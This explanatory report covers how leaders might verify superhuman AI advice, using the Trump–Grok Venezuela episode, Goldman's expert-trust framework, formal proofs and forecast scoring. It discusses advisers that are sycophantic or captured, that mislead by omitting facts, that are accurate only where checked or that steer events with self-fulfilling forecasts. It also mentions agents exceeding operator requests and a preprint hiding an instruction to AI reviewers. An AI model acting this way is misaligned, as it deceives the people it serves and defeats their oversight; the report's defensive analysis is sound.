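# How leaders could verify that advice from superhuman AI is correct and unbiased

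## The problem of advice its recipient cannot evaluate

Verifying advice from an AI system means finding out whether its claims are true and whether it serves the person who asked. This is routine when someone on the staff can redo the work, as when an economist reruns a forecast or a lawyer rereads a statute. It is no longer routine when the advice is superhuman, meaning that it rests on reasoning neither the leader nor the leader's human staff could produce or fully follow. Computer scientists use the term "scalable oversight" for research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Philosophers have long studied an older version of the problem, how laypeople deal with experts. In this report, "adviser" alone means the AI system, and people who give advice are called human advisers.

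### The president and Grok

Leaders already ask chatbots about affairs of state. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME profile of President Donald Trump published on 1 October, disclosed a December 2025 meeting in the Oval Office between Trump and Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and his legacy. At the time, he was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he accused of smuggling drugs, and he asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the passage that Goddard (2026) reproduced in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*, Grok called Maduro a repressive dictator with very little popular support and predicted that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his fall. Trump ordered the capture the following month, celebrations broke out, and officials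 told TIME that he came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

The account of Grok's answer rests on one unnamed official who was in the room, and it does not show that the answer influenced the decision. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) noted that no evidence had emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The campaign against Maduro was well advanced by the time of the meeting, and measures in that period included a maritime blockade and a terrorist designation of his government.

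On 28 October two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump to ask whether he had been seeking Grok's advice on official business (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They argued that every prompt he or his staff had put to a chatbot in the course of their duties, and every response, belonged to the United States and that the law required the White House to keep it. They wanted a briefing by 5 p.m. on 11 November, according to *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026). MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* lists questions that went well beyond Venezuela, including whether vendors can retain White House prompts or train models on them, and what stops staff from typing in classified information.

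A White House official replied through the press that the administration preserves all the records the law requires. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats After Report He Asked AI How Venezuelans* pointed out that the minority party could not compel a briefing. It added that the letter relies on the Presidential Records Act, which a Justice Department opinion declared unconstitutional in April, and that opponents are contesting that position in federal court.

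There is no public sign that the White House gave the briefing on Grok, and little else seems to have followed. The Democrats won both chambers in November and gain the power to subpoena on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026) in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. But the plans their tracker logged between 24 November and 1 December concern Nvidia, Google and the Department of Homeland Security's technology contractors. Raskin and Garcia signed a new letter to Trump that week, about Nvidia's chief executive.

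FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management also use Grok to varying degrees.

A competent specialist on Venezuela could have given Grok's answer on Maduro, or told the president what was wrong with it, so it was not superhuman advice. The passage in TIME mentions no such check, but one was available. Suppose instead that an AI adviser recommends a package of sanctions after weighing several million shipping and banking records against a model of how four hundred firms would respond. An analyst could look up any single record, but nobody on the staff could tell whether the adviser had weighed them properly. If they asked it to explain, they would get more reasoning that they could not evaluate.

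"Superhuman" describes a piece of advice relative to the people who receive it, not a fixed property of a system. The same system can outperform every analyst on staff on one question and fail another that a newspaper reader would get right.

### Mistaken, misaligned and captured advisers

Bad advice can be a simple mistake. On the morning of Maduro's capture, WIRED asked the free default versions of several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reports that ChatGPT insisted no invasion had happened. This was probably because its training data ended before the invasion and the version WIRED used did not look up the news.

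The Raskin-Garcia letter, citing a CNN report based on unnamed sources, describes a more dangerous case in which an intelligence report this year alleged that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military was preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. People can establish what a ship is carrying without the chatbot, but many of the judgements leaders want from an adviser are not facts they can check independently.

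A misaligned adviser pursues aims that nobody intended. Developers adjust a system in training until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing out its aims directly, so the system may fit the measure better than the purpose behind it. If human raters prefer agreeable answers, for instance, training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A president who asks a chatbot about his own legacy could easily get sycophantic answers, though Grok's answers on that subject are not public. Unintended aims can also affect what a system does, as in the 2026 incidents in which AI agents went beyond anything their operators had asked of them.

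A captured adviser serves whoever controls it instead of the person it advises. This worry underlies much of the letter. It recalls that Musk altered Grok to stop it giving "politically correct" responses, and that in July 2025 the chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The letter blames the outburst on Musk's changes and quotes Grok's own statement to that effect. That quotation is weak evidence, because a chatbot generates an account of its own modification the same way it generates any other text, without checking what the engineers did. The letter also came from the president's political opponents, six days before a midterm election. The episode supports the smaller claim that a chatbot's owner can change what it tells all its users at once, which is still a serious problem for a leader. Capture may also be secret. A hidden loyalty is a deliberately built-in and concealed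 disposition to serve a particular person or group.

A leader cannot tell from a single bad answer whether the cause was a mistake, capture or misalignment, but the three need very different remedies. Better information can correct a mistake, but it does not fix capture, where the leader needs a different supplier, and it may help a misaligned adviser pursue its actual goals more effectively.

Bias is also likely to be harder to notice than honest error. Honest errors occur more or less at random, on trivial questions as well as serious ones, so people will catch some of them. An adviser with an aim of its own has reason to be right on the questions people are likely to check.

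### Why "correct" and "unbiased" need separate checks

An adviser can mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to report, so checking each statement for truth does not rule out bias.

An adviser can greatly distort a leader's judgement by choosing which true facts to report. Suppose a leader wants to know whether an operation will succeed, and starts at even odds. Of ten independent facts that bear on the question, four should each double the odds of success and six should each halve them. Someone who knew all ten would multiply the odds by 2⁴ and divide by 2⁶, which gives 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. An adviser that wants the operation to go ahead reports only the four favourable facts. The leader's staff check all four and find them accurate. If the leader takes the list as complete, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent.

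Grok's reported answer that "many Venezuelans would likely celebrate" can be true and still leave out how the army would behave, who would govern afterward, and what the Venezuelans who did not celebrate would do. Nothing in the account suggests that Grok withheld any of this, and the president may not have asked. But confirming the celebrations would not have revealed an omission.

An adviser can also be unbiased and still be wrong half the time. Checking for correctness therefore means comparing the advice with the facts, while checking for bias means comparing it with what the adviser could have told the leader but didn't, or with what it would have told someone with different interests. Bias is harder to check because the omitted facts do not appear in the advice.

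### Goldman's novice

Leaders have always depended on people who know more than they do. In Plato's *Charmides* Socrates asks whether someone without medical knowledge can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took the question up again in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). His novice has no opinions of her own on a subject, or none that she trusts enough to decide by, and she faces two professed experts who contradict each other. John Hardwig, another philosopher, had argued that a layman's trust in experts is bound to be blind. Goldman thought that it need not be, at least not always, and he listed five kinds of evidence open to the novice:

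1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. agreement from further experts on one side or the other;
3. appraisal of the experts by other experts, including degrees and professional standing;
4. signs of interest or bias;
5. the experts' track records.

The list also applies to an AI adviser, and each item gives a leader something to check. But an AI adviser differs from Goldman's experts in ways that change how every item applies. It can exist in any number of copies, it has an owner and no career to lose, and its developer keeps most of its training private.

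Goldman divided an expert's statements into exoteric ones, which a novice can judge for herself, and esoteric ones, which she cannot. When an argument's premises are esoteric, she cannot weigh it on its merits, but she can still watch two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, she has an indirect reason to side with the first. Goldman warned that a quick, smooth reply may reflect only practice at replying. This warning applies to every exchange with a language model, because the model replies quickly and fluently whether it is right or wrong. Researchers have tried to make the method usable again through a procedure called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge.

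Agreement is worth only as much as the independence behind it, and Goldman put this in terms of probability. Let H be the disputed claim. When expert X asserts H, the novice should multiply her odds on H by

P(X asserts H | H is true) / P(X asserts H | H is false).

When a second expert, Y, agrees, she should multiply again by

P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H is true) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H is false).

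If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X says, both probabilities in the second fraction equal 1, so the fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Human experts are rarely, if ever, pure disciples, but it is easy to create AI systems that come close. If a ministry puts one question to a thousand copies of one model, the copies act almost like disciples of one another, even if their wording varies.

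Official approval of an AI system often does not establish whether its advice is good, which is what a leader needs to know. FedScoop notes that the Department of Agriculture is sponsoring xAI's bid for a FedRAMP High authorisation, a federal clearance for cloud services that covers data security but not the quality of advice. A coalition of more than 30 civic and public interest groups did address quality, telling the Office of Management and Budget in February that Grok had shown "persistent and escalating failures related to accuracy, neutrality, and safety". The groups could judge this because ordinary people can recognise the faults they listed, such as racist and false content. No human appraiser knows more than a superhuman adviser, so appraisers of its advice have to rely on indirect tests.

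Ownership matters most when a leader is judging an adviser's interests. A leader can learn about a human adviser's interests from their employers, investments and old speeches. An AI system's dispositions are encoded in billions of numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading them, and the interests a leader can see are its owner's. In December 2025, the chatbot's owner was in the Oval Office while the president typed or talked to it. The letter includes a question about chatbot use in the presence of outsiders such as Musk.

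Knowing the owner's interests, however, only shows a leader where to look for bias, and the leader still has to check whether the advice is biased. The letter cites Musk's large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies, as a security concern. If those interests had shaped Grok's answer, it would probably have discouraged the capture, but the reported answer encouraged it.

Goldman thought the track record might be the novice's best evidence, because a statement that only experts can evaluate when it is made can become one that anyone can check later. A layman cannot evaluate an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in advance, but he can see whether the eclipse happens on the day. Trump seems to have judged Grok in roughly this way, but on one vague prediction, which is far too little evidence. TIME describes Venezuelans celebrating in the streets, while the letter describes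 exiles celebrating in the United States, and the prediction that "many Venezuelans would likely celebrate" would be true in either case.

A leader who lacks expertise can learn about an AI adviser's reliability from testing that no human expert would tolerate. A tester can ask it ten thousand questions in an afternoon and repeat them in different words the next week. But the resulting track record applies only to the version tested, and the developer may replace that version without the leader noticing. A human expert who misleads a president risks disgrace, which gives the president some small protection. An AI adviser faces no such risk, and its developer risks its reputation mainly over errors that customers can detect.

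Scoring advice also requires a record of it. The National Archives tells federal agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on them to make decisions. If nobody kept a record of the Oval Office exchange, only one official's memory of it remains to compare with what happened in Venezuela.

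## Breaking the advice into claims that can be checked

A recommendation usually contains several kinds of claim, and a leader can check some of them far more easily than others. Suppose an adviser urges a government to spend $3 billion now on vaccine against an influenza strain that circulates in animals, and puts the chance of sustained human spread within 12 months at 20 per cent. The case and all its figures are invented. The health minister's epidemiologists cannot follow the model behind the 20 per cent, but they can write down what the advice consists of:

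- present facts, for instance that the strain has infected 31 farm workers since the spring and that nine of their samples carry a mutation that helps it enter human cells;
- a forecast, the 20 per cent;
- a causal claim, that doses bought now would avert losses that doses bought later would not;
- a value judgement, that averting those losses matters more than anything else the $3 billion could buy;
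- a list of options, which here has only two entries, buying now and waiting six months.

The table gives a check for each, and adds a row for relevant facts that the adviser did not report.

| Type of claim | Available check | Time needed | Doubt left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present facts | Look up the sources, call the laboratories, retest samples | Hours to days | Small for each fact checked, unless the sources share an error |
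| Forecast | Watch early indicators, then wait for the outcome | Weeks for indicators, 12 months for the outcome | Large, because a single outcome cannot show whether 20 per cent was right |
| Causal claim | Run a trial, or compare places that get the vaccine earlier and later | Weeks for antibodies, months or years for illness averted | Moderate to large, because nobody can test protection against an outbreak that never comes |
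| Value judgement | Restate it as an explicit trade-off and put in the leader's own weights | One meeting | No fact settles it, and the choice of what to measure can hide a weight |
| Options considered | Have other people list options before they see the advice | Days | Large, because an option nobody thought of stays missing |
| Facts left out | Search for evidence against the advice | Days to weeks, with no natural end | Large, because an empty search does not prove there was nothing to find |

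### Checking the facts

Leaders can start with claims about present facts, because these are quick to check and one false fact can invalidate the recommendation. The simplest check is to confirm that each cited source exists. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to the Retraction Watch news page *‘Give this paper a good review’*. They found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

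A clerk can catch an invented reference in a minute. Checking whether a real paper supports the claim takes much longer, and a ministry will be tempted to give that job to another AI system. But a source can contain text meant to mislead such a system. Retraction Watch reports that Nick Brown, who hunts for misconduct in research, found a preprint with an instruction for AI reviewers to give it a good review, written inside a figure in tiny type the same colour as the graph.

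Staff rarely have time to check everything, so they have to sample. Suppose the vaccine advice rests on 400 facts. If staff draw 60 at random and find no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 20 of the 400 are wrong. They should draw the sample after the adviser has delivered its advice, so that the adviser cannot take extra care over the facts they will check. Because even one remaining error could undermine the whole case, staff also need to check every fact that would change the recommendation if it were false, and sample only the rest.

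*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), a post from the research organisation Forethought, describes how this kind of work could let people doubt unsupported statements from AI systems and still believe statements backed by an argument they had broken into parts and spot-checked. The approach is sound, but it gets weaker as arguments get longer. If a conclusion needs 20 steps, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent.

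### What the advice leaves out

Omissions are harder to check than anything the adviser states, because staff have to find an omission before they can examine it. Searching for missing options can show that a list is incomplete, if it turns up even one, but it can't prove that the list is complete.

In the vaccine case, a procurement officer might suggest a third option, paying manufacturers to reserve capacity and ordering doses only if the strain begins to spread. Once someone has named this option, comparing it with the other two is ordinary work. The officer is more likely to think of it before reading a memo that treats the decision as a choice between buying and waiting. But the best option may be one that no human would think of. If the adviser found it and withheld it, leaders would not learn of it from the advice or from the officer.

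Staff can also ask the adviser what it would recommend if the purchase were impossible, and what evidence counts most against its view. This works fairly well if the adviser overlooked something by mistake, but less well if it is misaligned or captured, because it can again choose what to leave out.

A log of what the adviser read is better evidence than the adviser's own account. If the ministry runs the adviser on its own computers, ordinary software can record every document the adviser opens, and staff can read a sample of those it opened but did not cite. This could show whether the adviser left out relevant evidence it had found, but it would not uncover evidence the adviser never looked for.

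### Proofs that a program can check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The person checking does not need to know how anyone found the numbers, or to trust whoever did. If leaders could check all superhuman advice this way, they could use it safely without understanding it.

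Formal proof in mathematics comes closest to breaking an answer into claims that can all be checked. In the programming language Lean, each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Someone first writes a precise statement of the theorem in Lean. Any person or AI system can then supply a proof, and a program checks every step and accepts or rejects it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The company said the solution took about 88 hours to develop and 17 to formalise and verify, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

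On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more mathematics manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version might contain errors. Only about 42 per cent of the main results had been formalised by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

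The warning proved correct within a day. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a cluster that had no Lean proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

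Without Lean, mathematicians have to read the papers, which is slow and sometimes impossible. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could make no sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. With a Lean proof, he could have known that the theorem was true without following the paper.

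A confident, well-written argument is no substitute for claims that can be checked. Earlier in 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' tests, the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two passed expert review. Newer models are much stronger, but a reader still cannot tell from a proof's tone whether it is correct.

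Lean certifies only the formal statement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems on mathematics, is confident in Lean-checked solutions only if someone has formalised the problem correctly. Even then, a valid Lean proof doesn't show that the written argument it was based on is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true theorem with a false proof and asked for a Lean version. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. ChatGPT corrected the factorisation without saying so and produced a valid Lean proof.

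Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes work, though they do not claim the written proof is wrong. One estimate in the written paper requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

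The difference would matter to a minister who received a certified conclusion that a vaccine protects adults, along with an uncertified explanation of why it does. She could rely on the conclusion, but if she used the explanation to judge whether the vaccine would also protect children, she would be relying on reasoning that nobody had checked.

A certificate also cannot cover what the supplier withholds. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on firm mathematical foundations. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists, so other mathematicians cannot check it. Readers also cannot judge where the model is weak if they see only its successes. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that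 the model failed to solve as well, according to Infobae.

### Why policy advice rarely has this property

Some parts of a policy, as with the prime numbers, are easy to check even if they were hard to devise. A clerk can confirm that a vaccine delivery schedule never sends one lorry to two clinics at once, but confirming that no cheaper schedule exists is much harder.

The main recommendation is even harder to check, because its premises are about the world. A programmer could write a proof in Lean that if the risk and the loss averted by the doses each reach certain thresholds, then buying costs less on average than waiting. Lean would accept the proof at once, but the minister would learn almost nothing, because the proof assumes the very things she doubts, which are the size of the risk and the effect of the doses.

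Feedback on policy and strategy is also worse than in engineering. Forethought contrasts building technology with understanding the world, which includes forecasting, policy and geopolitical strategy. Engineers usually find out sooner whether something works, and they can use more precise mathematical models. People who work on policy must combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias.

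*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that strategic advice is harder to verify than proofs but argues that people can still test it. The stronger tests it suggests include scoring a system's forecasts, asking it to predict what particular experts would conclude after deliberation, and having it play strategy games such as Civilization. The lighter ones include looking for contradictions and demanding detailed justification for surprising claims. A commenter objected that testing was the tricky part and that people might never gain enough confidence to use such a system. The author agreed that testing was difficult but replied that people should be equally suspicious of most humans.

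The commenter's argument is stronger when the advice is superhuman. Predicting what experts would say cannot verify the parts of the advice that go beyond what experts know, and international politics lacks the fixed rules of a game. Forecasting is more promising because events show whether a forecast was right, and people can check the result without being as clever as the adviser.

### Drawing predictions out of the advice

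The minister's staff can begin by asking what should happen in the next few weeks if the adviser is right. A useful early indicator has a threshold, a date and a named source for checking whether it came true. Grok's prediction that many Venezuelans would celebrate had none of these. For the influenza strain, an indicator might be that by 1 March the national laboratory will have confirmed at least three human cases with no known animal contact.

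The staff then ask how likely the indicator is in each case. Suppose the adviser answers 60 per cent if sustained spread is coming within the year and 10 per cent if it is not. Write S for sustained spread and E for the indicator. The 20 per cent forecast then implies:

P(E) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20

P(S | E) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60 per cent

P(S | not E) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10 per cent

So the adviser should raise its forecast to 60 per cent if the cases appear and cut it to 10 per cent if they do not. Staff can ask for these numbers in separate sessions and check whether they are consistent. If they are not, at least one is wrong, and staff can discover this without knowing any virology. If they are consistent, they could still be wrong.

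Staff should add indicators of their own to the adviser's, because an adviser could inflate its record by proposing events that were going to happen anyway. An indicator that is equally likely with or without a coming outbreak provides no evidence about the outbreak, so staff should look for indicators that are much more likely in one case than in the other. A single result proves little, but with a few dozen, staff can begin to score the adviser, for example with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probability and outcome.

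The next step is to ask for conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if the government takes a stated action. The adviser might estimate how many people will die within two years if the government buys the vaccine, and how many if it waits. The difference between these estimates can be a badly misleading measure of the effect of buying, because the fact that the government bought the vaccine may be a sign that the outlook had worsened.

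Suppose the surveillance data are equally likely to turn out bad or good. If they are bad, the government buys the vaccine nine times out of ten, and there will be 30,000 deaths with the vaccine or 50,000 without. If they are good, it buys one time in ten, and there will be 1,000 deaths with the vaccine or 2,000 without. The vaccine saves lives in both cases. But expected deaths given that the government buys are 0.9 × 30,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 27,100, and given that it does not buy, they are 0.1 × 50,000 + 0.9 × 2,000 = 6,800. A careless reader could conclude that buying the vaccine causes about four times as many deaths. Staff can avoid this mistake by asking the adviser to suppose that the government decides today by tossing a coin, so that the choice gives no information about the virus.

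Staff should also get a forecast for the rejected option, although the government will never see most of that future. The forecast commits the adviser to a specific claim about how much better its recommendation is, and staff may still be able to check parts of it. For example, if the adviser recommended acting quickly because the price of a dose would double within six months, staff can watch what other governments pay. They can also look at what happens in countries that waited, if those countries are similar enough.

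A trial tests the causal claim more directly. Before spending the $3 billion, the government could randomly assign a few hundred volunteers to receive the vaccine or a placebo, then measure their antibodies some weeks later. That would show whether the vaccine provokes an immune response, but not how many deaths it prevents, since the strain is not yet spreading among people.

If the government does buy, it can draw lots to decide which districts receive doses first. Districts still waiting serve as a comparison group, and every district eventually gets doses. But doses in one district may protect its neighbours, which makes the vaccine look less effective than it is. And if the strain never spreads, staff will learn about side effects and uptake but little about how much loss the vaccine prevents.

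### Predictions that change their own outcome

A leader who acts on a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose the government will vaccinate farm workers if the adviser puts the risk of sustained spread at 10 per cent or more. The risk is 20 per cent without those vaccinations and 4 per cent with them. If the adviser forecasts 20 per cent, the government vaccinates and the risk falls to 4 per cent. If the adviser forecasts 4 per cent, the government does nothing and the risk stays at 20 per cent. No single forecast can be right once the government has responded to it, but the adviser can correctly forecast the risk with vaccinations and the risk without them. Staff therefore need to know what the adviser assumed the government would do when it made its original forecast of 20 per cent.

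Self-defeating forecasts are also hard to judge afterwards. If the government vaccinates the workers and no outbreak follows, critics will call the warning a false alarm and the minister will say that the vaccine worked. A year without an outbreak is 96 per cent likely if the vaccinations cut the risk to 4 per cent and 80 per cent likely if they did nothing, so it multiplies the odds that they worked by only 1.2. That is very weak evidence for the minister and none for her critics.

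Other forecasts fulfil themselves. Suppose the adviser publishes an 80 per cent chance that pharmacies will run out of antiviral drugs. People hoard them, and the risk becomes 80 per cent. Had it published 10 per cent, people would have bought as usual and the risk would have been 10 per cent. Either forecast would have been accurate, so the adviser could have kept an excellent record with either one, even though its choice determined whether a shortage was likely. Similarly, if an adviser predicts that a neighbouring state will mobilise, a leader may mobilise first and cause the neighbour to do the same.

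Staff would not be able to tell from accuracy scores alone that an adviser was steering events in this way. They can ask it what it would have forecast if nobody were going to see the number, and treat a large difference from its actual forecast as a warning. They can also have a separate office collect some forecasts and keep them sealed until the dates they cover have passed, so that neither the leader nor the public can react to them. The office should seal only forecasts that the leader does not need for a decision.

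## Scoring the adviser's track record

Once events have settled a few dozen of an adviser's predictions, staff can calculate its Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the adviser gave for an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. An adviser that always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

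An adviser that exaggerates its confidence makes its expected score worse. If its best estimate is 70 per cent, it can expect a score of 0.21 if it reports 70 per cent, 0.25 if it reports 90 per cent and 0.30 if it claims certainty.

### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is calibrated if events given 30 per cent happen about 30 per cent of the time, and so on for every other probability. Calibration alone is worth very little. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days in some city, and a forecaster says "30 per cent" every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is

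0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

but nobody who listens to her learns when to carry an umbrella. Her colleague says 90 per cent on a quarter of the days and 10 per cent on the rest. It rains on nine in ten of the days he marked as wet and one in ten of the others, so he is perfectly calibrated too, but he scores 0.09.

What he has and she lacks is resolution, the ability to separate occasions when the event will happen from occasions when it won't. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts:

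Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, staff group the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and f, the share of all events that happened. Uncertainty is f × (1 − f), so it depends on the questions and not on the forecaster. The first forecaster gets 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and her colleague gets 0 − 0.12 + 0.21 = 0.09.

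Leaders can correct for bad calibration themselves. If events that the adviser rates at 90 per cent happen 75 per cent of the time, staff can read its 90 as 75. Developers do something similar with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from past forecasts to past outcomes. Using one curve for all questions can pull good extreme forecasts too far towards the middle, so *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* adds a separate correction for each source of questions. No such adjustment would help the forecaster who says 30 per cent every day, because every day would still get the same forecast.

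The uncertainty term also means that staff can't compare raw scores from different sets of questions. In a desert where it rains on 5 per cent of days, anyone can score 0.0475 by forecasting a 5 per cent chance of rain every day, which is better than the skilled forecaster's 0.09 in the rainier city. A vendor that advertises a low Brier score may have chosen easy questions. The score becomes informative when staff can compare it with another score on the same questions, such as that of a human forecaster, a prediction market, or a rule that always predicts no change.

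### How many predictions it takes

On the main feed of the forecasting platform Metaculus, about 70 per cent of questions resolve No. Someone who knew nothing and answered No every time would therefore be right about 70 per cent of the time. Suppose an adviser's true rate on such questions is 80 per cent. To tell it apart from that known baseline, a tester needs roughly

n = (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 152

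resolved questions. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If the adviser's true rate is only 75 per cent, the number rises to about 640.

These figures hold only if the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same war aren't independent, because a ceasefire may settle them all. If 150 questions fall into 15 clusters of ten, and outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of 0.3, the 150 questions give about as much information as 40 independent ones.

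Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) shows how fragile a short record is. Good Judgment sells the predictions of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It compared their forecasts for 16 Senate races with the prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket scored 0.101, and lower scores are better. Alaska was still too close to call, and those scores assumed that the Democrat would win there. If she lost, the superforecasters' score would rise to 0.108 and Polymarket's to 0.130. The superforecasters would still be ahead, but one race would have changed their score by more than their original lead. The same national mood also affected all the races, so they amounted to fewer than 16 independent tests.

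A single success proves even less. Suppose a leader thinks an adviser is equally likely to be good or mediocre, and asks it an easy question that a good adviser would get right 95 per cent of the time and a mediocre one 85 per cent. If the answer is right, the probability that the adviser is good becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53 per cent.

That is about as much as Trump could have learned from Grok's prediction on Venezuela, if it was an easy one. It would take 20 correct answers in a row to raise the leader's confidence that the adviser is good from 50 to 90 per cent. The leader would learn far more from a wrong answer, which would lower that confidence from 50 to 25 per cent, because mediocre advisers miss such a question three times as often as good ones. Correct answers to harder questions count for more. If a good adviser would get a question right 60 per cent of the time and a mediocre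 one 30 per cent, one correct answer raises the leader's confidence from 50 to 67 per cent.

### Seed questions

Leaders often need advice on questions whose answers won't be known in time, or ever. A health minister, for example, may want to know how many people a new pandemic strain would kill if it spread. Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants have the same problem with accidents that have never happened. Roger Cooke's "classical model" of expert judgement, from his 1991 book, addresses this problem by also asking experts seed questions, whose answers the tester knows or soon will. The model then weights each expert's other answers by their score on the seed questions.

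Experts typically answer each question with three numbers: a low value that they give the truth a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they give it a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. Over 20 seed questions, a calibrated expert should have about one true value below her low value, nine between her low value and median, nine between her median and high value, and one above her high value. Suppose the actual counts are four, seven, five and four. Cooke's measure of statistical accuracy is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which here is about 0.005.

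An expert could avoid such misses by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, which is higher when ranges are narrow. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. In practice, accuracy affects the weight far more than informativeness does. An expert with an accuracy of 0.40 and an informativeness of 1 gets 40 times the weight of one with an accuracy of 0.005 and an informativeness of 2.

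Volcanologists on Montserrat have used the method for years, and the World Health Organization used it to estimate how much disease comes from contaminated food. In 33 professional studies after 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting the hypothesis that an expert is calibrated. Half scored below 0.005, which is as bad as the expert with eight misses in 20. But 25 of the 33 panels included one or more experts who passed, and their answers to the seed questions showed who they were. Reputation is a poor substitute for this test, since in the few studies where experts rated one another, the ratings correlated negatively with performance.

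Weighting experts by their seed scores gave the best combined forecast in 26 of the 33 studies. That figure overstates how well the method works, because the studies used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results. Researchers have since set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the others. Performance weighting still beat equal weighting, although it lost some of its accuracy. Nearly all of this evidence comes from practitioners of the method.

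Seed questions should come from the field in which a leader wants advice. In an early study, experts' scores on general-knowledge questions from an almanac did not predict how well they did in their own field. A minister who wants advice on influenza should therefore put little weight on an adviser's record on elections or oil prices. She should ask about things like next month's hospital admissions or unpublished laboratory results.

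One advantage of testing an AI adviser this way is that it can answer hundreds of seed questions. Panels of human experts rarely answer more than a few dozen, because experts will sit for only a few hours. However, if a seed question's answer is already public, the AI may have read it.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

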